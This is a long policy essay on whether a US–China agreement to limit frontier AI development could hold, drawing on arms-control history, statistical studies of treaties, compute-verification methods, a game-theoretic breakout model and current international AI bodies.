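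Inspections could be especially risky for AI. A data centre that trains frontier models contains some of a lab's most valuable secrets and may also be used for military work. An inspector who can see exactly what its chips are doing might learn how to copy the models or sabotage them. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections of civilian sites in open societies to reveal fewer military secrets, so private ownership reduces the risk a little, more in the United States than in China.

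### The Washington Naval Treaty and the move to cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were each planning large and expensive fleets of battleships. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to scrap or cancel dozens of large warships and, with a few exceptions, to build no new battleships for ten years. The treaty capped total battleship tonnage in a ratio of 5 each for the United States and Britain to 3 for Japan, with less for France and Italy.

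The treaty didn't provide for inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it didn't need them, because battleships were huge and took years to build, usually in open shipyards. Spies and newspapers would report a new one long before it was ready. Spies couldn't tell whether a ship was slightly over the weight limit, but the British navy thought such violations hardly mattered.

Aircraft were much harder to limit, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors had managed to monitor Germany's forces after the war, but Britain didn't want inspectors on its own soil. Its weapons stocks were dangerously low, and it feared that France would stop believing in its promise of protection if the French found out.

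The battleship limits held for more than a decade, but competition moved to cruisers. The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many cruisers a navy could build. Navies began building cruisers up to those limits, and Britain started more than a dozen between 1924 and 1928. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited the number of cruisers that Britain, the United States and Japan could have. In 1934, Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

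A large data centre uses an enormous amount of electricity and, like a battleship, is hard to hide, but it takes much less time to build than a battleship. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a frontier facility that took about four months to build and recommends four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement, so that the remaining members can respond to a newcomer.

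AI labs can also redirect their work more easily than navies could. Finke notes that progress would continue under a cap on training compute, because labs could still improve their data and algorithms. A navy needed years to design and build a new kind of cruiser, while a lab can move chips from one kind of training to another almost immediately. An AI agreement that limits only one input would probably lose its effect faster than the Washington treaty did.

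Governments in 1922 also saved money by building fewer battleships, which earned nothing in peacetime. An AI limit would cost companies revenue and delay useful products, so members of the agreement would want to know when it would end. Finke looked at eight arms control and environmental agreements, including the Washington treaty, and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole agreement. Negotiators of an AI agreement would therefore have little precedent for writing such conditions.

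### The Baruch Plan and who goes first

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American negotiator Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous atomic activities, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and get rid of those it had.

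Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and detailed controls would follow.

Both proposals would have eliminated atomic bombs, but each was risky for one side during the transition. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union wasn't building its own. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

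A better order of steps might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had already started a large bomb programme and the two sides also disagreed about the veto. The case shows why a leader and a follower may disagree about the first step even if both say they want the same result.

The gap is smaller in AI, which should make the first step easier. Chinese labs are months behind American ones and have powerful models of their own, so both countries could stop at the same time without either having to disarm first. But a freeze would preserve the American lead, so China might insist on catching up before agreeing to one.

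Giving up existing AI systems would be harder than giving up bombs was, because inspectors can watch technicians take a bomb apart, but a lab can't easily prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. An agreement that limits future training therefore looks more realistic than one that requires labs to destroy their existing models.

### How verification grew from SALT to START

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range nuclear weapons, but the negotiations failed. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded in 1972 with a similar idea. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missile silos without inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

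SALT I limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. As with the cruisers, competition moved to what the agreement did not limit, and both countries added warheads.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 needed inspectors because it banned missiles on mobile launchers, which could be hidden from satellites. American negotiators at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but their government later decided it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms, because they might learn about stealth technology and other secrets.

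The negotiators settled on a narrower US proposal to station inspectors at a single Soviet factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had concluded that their military objected to inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real secrets. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), inspectors also measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside.

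The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, went further, with a dozen kinds of on-site inspection and regular data exchanges. A 1989 American assessment, which Gan cites, divided verification into collecting information, judging how much a violation matters, and having time to respond to it.

The world's nuclear stockpiles fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 in recent years. The Cold War ended during the same period, so the decline can't all be attributed to the treaties. Some of the progress in verification has also been undone. The United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014 and left it in 2019. Inspections under New START, a later agreement, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

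Arms control took about two decades to move from counting weapons by satellite to detailed inspections, and there may be less time to do the same for AI. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI is digital, that it changes faster than nuclear weapons did, and that private companies lead its development. Nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements that both sides accepted, but no comparable test can show in advance that an AI system is harmless.

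That last difference matters less for an agreement that limits how much compute labs use, since inspectors can count chips. The nuclear treaties suggest starting with limits that each country can check from outside and adding inspections later. But checking a limit on what labs do with their chips would require access to the data centres from the start.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

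The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme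 had existed.

Inspections might not have stopped it. A plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and a weapons programme needs only small amounts of material to get started. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection system, partly because it thought cheaters would escape detection and partly because inspectors could expose its biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the system revealed too much unrelated information without revealing enough about cheating.

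A secret attempt to train a frontier model from scratch should be easier to find than a secret bioweapons laboratory, because training needs so many chips and so much electricity. Secret research in a known data centre is closer to the Soviet case, because from outside it could look the same as running models for customers.

The convention also suggests that a country can gain by signing a ban and then cheating. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, so the Soviet Union was developing its own after its rival had stopped. Without monitoring, a lab or country could gain in the same way by promising to pause AI development and secretly continuing while its rivals paused.

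### Do treaties change what countries do?

Four famous cases can't show how often treaties work. In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of statistical studies on the question. As Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. About 82 of those gave enough detail to combine in an analysis, which covered 53 treaties.

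In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman converted the results of studies on treaties to Z-statistics, which compare an effect with its margin of error, because the studies measured very different things, from child labour to pollution. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The paper reports no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security, and some may have done harm. For example, studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with an increase in child labour.

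Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only feature of treaty design associated with better results. Provisions for transparency, oversight and complaints made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups also seemed to do better.

These results are less discouraging for AI than they seem. The review covered only treaties with more than two parties, which excludes SALT, INF and START and would exclude an AI agreement between the United States and China. A Z-statistic also depends on sample size, so a small effect in a large study can score higher than a large effect in a small one. Finding no measurable effect may only mean that researchers lacked good data, which is common for secret weapons programmes.

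The finding on small groups is encouraging, since few countries can build frontier AI, but the finding on enforcement is less so. No court can fine the United States or China against its will, so the main penalty would probably be that the other country would start racing again or restrict trade.

Researchers have studied the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, in more detail. It allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from getting them. Those other members accept international inspections, and the treaty promises them access to civilian nuclear technology in return. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea has withdrawn and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

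A simple comparison of members and non-members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) can't show what the treaty achieved. Some members never wanted nuclear weapons and would have gone without them anyway. Others may have joined reluctantly under pressure from allies, or come to regret joining after a change of government. Governments have good reason to hide which group they belong to. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, 6 of 13 statistical studies found less proliferation among members, and the other 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship.

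Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve this problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to join the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. They put the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14 percent for members and 6.65 percent for non-members, nearly six times as high.

That is a large difference, and a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse it. But the method can match countries only on what researchers can observe, which excludes a secret wish for nuclear weapons. CSIS considers the study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that this approach can settle the question. The NPT seems to have helped, though by an uncertain amount.

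The leading nuclear powers kept their weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so for AI the treaty is better evidence about keeping newcomers out than about slowing the leaders. Like nuclear material, advanced chips are scarce and hard to make, so a group of leading countries could restrict access to them. Unlike a nuclear weapon, however, an open-weight model can be downloaded by anyone.

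Even a treaty that everyone obeys may have achieved little. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that countries generally comply with international agreements, often with little enforcement, but disagreed that this makes enforcement unimportant. Countries may comply because the treaties they sign require little more than they would have done anyway, much as nearly all drivers in a town would obey a speed limit of 150 kilometres an hour.

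On this view, the most important feature of a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it makes countries depart from what they would otherwise have done. A deeper treaty gives each member more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement. Downs later found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in a set of environmental agreements. This fits the argument but doesn't show that enforcement made the deeper agreements succeed.

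A deep AI agreement would make the leading labs give up months of progress that they badly want. If Downs and colleagues are right, it would need much stronger enforcement than an agreement to publish safety plans or share test results. All six companies may well meet the White House Accord's December deadlines, but hiring an auditor costs them so little that, by the same reasoning, their compliance would be almost no evidence that they would keep a promise to slow down.

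## What would an agreement to limit AI development need in order to hold?

An agreement that made the leading labs give up months of progress would make cheating tempting. It could last only if members were likely to notice cheating in time to respond, and if each was better off staying than leaving. Three recent proposals outline possible terms.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to stop progress toward superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) until it is safe to continue. They think this could take decades.

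The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to slow AI development together, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. The aim is to spread over about a decade what might otherwise happen in a year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

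Finke assumes a limit on training compute like the one in the MIRI draft and concentrates on how it should end.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main limit** | Training compute and some AI research | A ceiling on capability that rises over time | Training compute |
| **Members** | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | The United States and China, then other countries | NATO members and China |
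| **Response to a breach** | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Both sides lose most of their new compute | Mainly a loss of reputation |
| **End** | When the dangers are under control | Restart in 2040 | After five years, with a possible two-year extension |

### What should it limit?

The MIRI draft bans new training runs above 10^24 operations, though people could keep using existing models. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. It would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

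A limit on compute weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 operations could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 today. The draft agreement therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or verification harder. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think it is necessary here.

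Plan A also slows research on algorithms but lets countries keep building data centres. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, gives two reasons. Countries can count and guard chips, while an algorithm can leak to a secret project. Extra compute also lets labs choose safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in words people can read.

The drawback, which Tom Davidson discusses in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, is that if the agreement collapses, everyone has far more compute to race with. If a race without an agreement would almost certainly end in extinction, a faster race can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have kept progress slow and the risk at 10 percent, the extra compute could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise have existed. *Additional research for Plan A*, by one of the plan's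 authors, suggests studying a version that mainly limits compute, which it says would be easier to enforce.

### Who has to join?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. An agreement could therefore begin with the two countries, but the limits would eventually have to be enforced in others too.

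In the MIRI draft, the United States and China form an executive council that can admit other powerful states later. A small council can change the rules more easily when the technology changes. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator, and every country could check what the others were doing, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors. The plan would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain.

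The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to Plan A, argues in *Introducing Plan A* that China has a good reason to sign because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States has more to give up because it is ahead, and the MIRI draft lists the loss of that lead among the agreement's drawbacks.

Neither government has shown that it wants such a deal. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. Plan A puts its own chance of happening at between 3 and 15 percent. The objection is a strong reason not to treat Plan A as a forecast, but governments that changed their minds after an accident would still need terms to negotiate over.

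### How would members check compliance?

Inspectors would have to determine whether the declared chips are doing what their owner says and whether there are any undeclared ones. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that chips are the natural thing to check because frontier training needs huge numbers of them and large data centres are easier to observe than data or algorithms. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could also track new ones from the factory.

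Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed the available methods.

| Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips stay in their data centres | Could start immediately |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Many kinds of violation | Well established in other fields |
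| Chips that report their own location | Where chips are, without a visit | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Slow data links between groups of chips | The chips can run models but can't efficiently train large ones | Needs small changes to existing technology |
| A secure processor attached to each chip | The chip's work matches its owner's declaration | One version might take under two years to design and test |
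| Repeating a sample of the declared work | The owner's records are accurate | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |

The last two methods support what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a record of what its chips did, and inspectors check part of it. If 1 percent of the entries were false and a check always exposed a false entry, inspectors who checked 300 entries at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry.

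Inspectors then add up the time they can't account for. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they can perform about 10^26 operations a month. If inspectors can account for 99 percent of that, the remaining 1 percent is 10^24 operations, which is the most the MIRI draft would allow for a single training run. In a data centre ten times as large, inspectors would have to account for 99.9 percent to leave the same remainder. Building more compute, as under Plan A, therefore makes verification harder.

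Checking records could also expose trade or military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman found to be the central problem in arms control. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a partial solution in which equipment on the data centre's network collects evidence and a separate computer with no outside connection examines a random sample. Inspectors could then learn whether the records are accurate without taking the data away.

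Plan A is optimistic about monitoring. It estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips and that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

Scher and Thiergart are more cautious and say most of the methods need years of research. But they think physical access can often replace missing technology. An agreement could begin with many inspectors and use fewer as the equipment improved, if both governments were willing to let the inspectors in. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that government and industry start building prototypes together now.

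### When is monitoring worth its cost?

More monitoring makes cheating riskier, but it also makes the agreement more expensive. Gan models both effects in a game between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The two countries consider pausing capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. The follower's payoff comes second in each cell.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
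|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan chose the game's payoffs to illustrate the argument. Each payoff combines a country's chance of avoiding a catastrophe, its share of control over the outcome and its development costs. Without monitoring, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries advance and each gets 1.0.

Now suppose one country attempts a breakout, a secret advance during the pause. If the other country doesn't find out in time, the cheater gets 3.2. If the other country does find out, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because that country would get only 0.6 if it kept waiting. A breakout with a 32 percent chance of discovery is worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 = 2.5 on average, the same as keeping the agreement. If the chance of discovery is any higher, cheating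 is worth less than complying.

The response window is the time in which discovering a breakout still helps. If monitoring uncovers a breakout at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance of discovery within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A 32 percent chance requires *mw* to be 0.383, so with a 12-month window *m* has to be about 0.032. Halving the window doubles the rate required.

In the example, monitoring costs each country 27*m*. The agreement is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that level of monitoring, the shortest window that still deters cheating is 0.383/(1.5/27), or 6.89 months.

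The general condition is that each country's window must be at least

η ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]/(*C* − *R*),

where *C* is its payoff from cooperation, *R* from a race and *T* from a successful breakout, and η is the cost of a unit of monitoring. Cooperation is possible if each country gains at least as much from it as it has to pay for enough monitoring to make cheating a bad bet. It isn't guaranteed, because two countries that each expect the other to cheat will still race.

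### Why would the agreement run out of time?

The window for responding to a secret programme shrinks as the pause goes on, because both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding compute. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts in month 24 has 16 times as much as one that starts on the first day and closes the same gap sooner.

| Month of the pause | Follower's time to catch up | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
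|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave both countries worse off than they would be in a race, which has a payoff of 1.0. The countries could not anticipate this by comparing their models, because the gap between the models hasn't changed.

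| Change to the example | Window needed | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 months | 10.9 |

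Matching the leader's safety research cuts the assumed chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent. This makes cooperation worth more, so the countries are less tempted to cheat and will pay for more monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until about four months of the pause remain, when a secret programme no longer has time to catch up before the planned restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need almost 14 months remaining but have only 12 at the start.

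Gan's result suggests limiting the growth of compute as well as its use, since the window wouldn't shrink without that growth. Plan A does the opposite. Its five-year pause is also much longer than 18.9 months, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because Gan's pause begins at a much lower level of capability.

### How much do Gan's dates depend on his assumptions?

When the agreement can hold depends heavily on what governments believe about the danger. With the risks from Gan's own scenario, a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. If another country broke the agreement, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart development, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. If full-speed development by the leader carries a 25 percent risk instead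 of 75 percent, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost at once.

Gan's example also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still finish first, in month 39.6. A breakout is therefore worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it for military advantage.

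Rivals that are more alike have less time to respond. If copying the leader supplies only 41 percent of the follower's initial progress, rather than 81 percent, cooperation ends after 2.5 months. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, the agreement can't start unless monitoring becomes cheaper. Gan also fixes the leader's window for a breakout at 12 months. If that window shrinks as compute grows, cooperation can end at month 12.4 instead of month 18.9.

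The game favours cooperation by assuming that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that inspections, though they cost money, reveal no secrets. But it also leaves out repeated renewals, which could help cooperation by giving countries a longer future to protect. The shrinking window is a more reliable finding than any of the dates, because it depends only on compute growing and the follower being able to do some research of its own.

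### What should happen after a breach?

The MIRI draft starts enforcement with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and allows members to disrupt a dangerous project if those fail. Finke assumes that members can't switch off each other's data centres, so the main penalty for a great power is damage to its reputation. That is a weak deterrent if the country expects that breaking out of the agreement would decide the race.

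Plan A tries to use the location of data centres to penalise a country for breaking the agreement. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada. Neither country could defend them, so each would destroy its own before the other could seize them. According to Forethought, American chips would also need regular encrypted permission from China to keep running. If the agreement collapsed, each country would be left with a smaller reserve of compute, in proportion to what it had before the deal.

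This arrangement, called mutually assured compute destruction, is meant to keep the stockpile from making a renewed race more dangerous. But most disputes would be much smaller, and a country is unlikely to destroy its most valuable investments because the other side filed a late report or refused one inspection. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether the plan amounts to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" and criticizes it for having no procedure to settle disagreements before they escalate that far.

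The authors' own estimates support this criticism. They put the chance that the agreement would collapse or seriously weaken within ten years at about 48 percent. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk from a secret project that overtakes the agreement at only about 20 percent. If those guesses are roughly right, negotiators should put at least as much effort into settling disputes as into catching cheats.

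### How should an agreement change or end?

Members of an agreement need a way to relax its limits once AI is safer. Finke judges possible conditions for doing so mainly by whether they reflect how dangerous AI actually is, then by whether they leave governments enough freedom, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, and whether earlier treaties used something similar. No condition does well on all four criteria.

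A fixed end date for the agreement is clear and familiar, but it isn't tied to safety, and labs might spend the last months preparing to resume development as fast as possible. A council of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its judgment. A period without accidents would show little about the stronger models that the agreement had prevented anyone from building.

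Technical tests can also give false confidence. In one case Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the members couldn't agree on conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. Finke would also let a country leave early in extraordinary circumstances, but only because an outsider might be able to build frontier AI. The United States used a similar clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had no end date.

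Scher and colleagues list stricter possible conditions, including a field of safety research with years of success, expert agreement that its methods work, and a single development project under global monitoring. Finke points out that the last condition could give a veto to any country whose participation it required.

Plan A treats waiting too long as the bigger risk, because agreements fall apart, secret projects advance, and better chips and algorithms make dangerous AI easier to build. It proposes using the pause to have expert-level AI work on safety under close guard. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent if the plan goes well for ten years, 50 percent with a simple ten-year cap on compute, and 20 percent with no slowdown. The 95 percent estimate assumes that the plan lasts ten years, which is the hardest part to achieve.

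Scher and colleagues reply that early expert-level systems may be neither trustworthy nor good enough at safety research to solve the problem. If they are right, a plan that depends on those systems is risky. A halt lasting decades is also risky if, as Plan A argues, long agreements rarely survive.

### Could threats of sabotage replace a treaty?

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued that countries may be able to deter each other without an agreement. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state rushed to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to try. The three men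 believe the AI powers already deter each other in this way.

Under Gan's payoffs, a country caught cheating on the agreement still gets 1.0 from the race that follows, so deterring it takes a 32 percent chance of being caught. If sabotage left the country with nothing, a 22 percent chance of being caught and stopped would be enough. But the rival would have to find the project without inspectors, and the sabotage would have to work.

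Longterm Wiki lists the main objections, which come from researchers at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy:

- Rivals may not see a dash in time, because dangerous research can look like ordinary work from outside.
- Nobody has defined how much progress would justify an attack. A line drawn too early would threaten normal research, while one drawn too late might be useless.
- An attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war.
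- Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first on the basis of uncertain intelligence.

Advances in technology can also make deterrence temporary, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in work cited by Gan. A country might protect its data centres better, or finish developing its AI before a rival could act.

Supporters reply that the threat could help bring about an agreement, since states that fear sabotage have a reason to define forbidden projects and let others check for them. Inspections would help with the first two objections, but the danger of war would remain if sabotage were the final penalty, as it is in the MIRI draft. Plan A tries to reduce that danger by having each country destroy its own data centres, which would be located outside both countries' territory.

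## What have existing international bodies and talks done about the race?

Existing international bodies and agreements are used to share facts, set standards, handle incidents or ask developers to limit what they do. An enforceable limit on AI development would need someone to inspect data centres and someone to respond to breaches, and no international body can yet do either.

| Body or agreement | Main job | Who takes part | What it can require |
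|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Sharing facts | 40 experts, serving as individuals | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue | Sharing views | All UN members | Nothing |
| Network of national AI institutes | Standards for testing | Ten founding members, including the US, Britain and the EU but not China | Nothing |
| China's proposed world AI organisation | Development and standards | Open to all countries | No powers over labs announced |
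| Paris Call | Testing and incident alerts | Six countries and ten companies | Nothing, because its promises are voluntary |
| US–China dialogue and channel | Handling incidents | The two governments | Nothing in the published terms |
| Seoul commitments | Limiting conduct | 16 companies at first | Nothing, because each company sets its own limits |

None of these bodies or talks changes what a developer gains by being first. At most, they can change how dangerous governments think AI is and how much governments trust one another.

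### Sharing facts at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The panel's members serve for three years and summarise research on AI's risks, benefits and effects each year. They don't cover military uses or tell governments what to do. The dialogue is an annual meeting, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Its chairs write a summary, but its members don't make commitments.

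In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which is home to all three leading labs, and Paraguay voted against it.

A panel without powers could still affect the race by changing what governments believe. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, two firms do better by slowing down together only if the hazard from racing exceeds about 5 percent a year. If two governments faced similar payoffs and estimated the hazard at 3 percent, they would prefer to race. If a panel convinced both that it was 8 percent, they would have a reason to negotiate.

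Climate science shows both the influence and the limits of international scientific reports. Governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, and its first report, in 1990, helped bring about the UN climate convention two years later. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions have since risen by more than half. Most governments came to agree on the danger, but each country still gained by letting others make the cuts.

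On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea. The UN also has little power to impose a framework, because General Assembly resolutions on such matters are only recommendations, and the United States and China can each veto binding Security Council resolutions.

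### Common tests and voluntary standards

The network of AI safety institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The British and American institutes have tested some frontier models before release, but only because the labs agreed, and neither institute can block a release.

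The network's most useful work for a future agreement may be on measurement. In their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in method could affect the results. Countries that wanted to limit capability would have to solve this problem first. Kaplan found a similar problem with OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss figures, which aren't directly comparable. But the network can't agree on a common test with China, which isn't a member.

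China has proposed its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and suggested the city as the organisation's headquarters. It would coordinate rules and technical standards and help developing countries use AI. At the 2026 conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, according to Asia Times.

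Few of those countries could build a frontier model, so an organisation made up of them would do little to slow the leaders. It could have more effect on standards. If the Chinese-led organisation and the American and European institutes adopt incompatible tests, a later agreement between the two sides will be harder to write.

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. France, Canada and four other countries signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic made promises that one of their two closest competitors didn't make, which is possible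 only because the promises require so little.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have held direct talks. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. The delegations were poorly matched, as Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

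The American and Chinese governments then went more than two years without official AI talks, as the Tsinghua University researcher Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume them, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took charge of the American side.

During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for reporting incidents. Both official texts, printed in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), include these measures, and neither limits what anyone may build. The texts differ mainly in what they call the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White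 House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still calls it AI.

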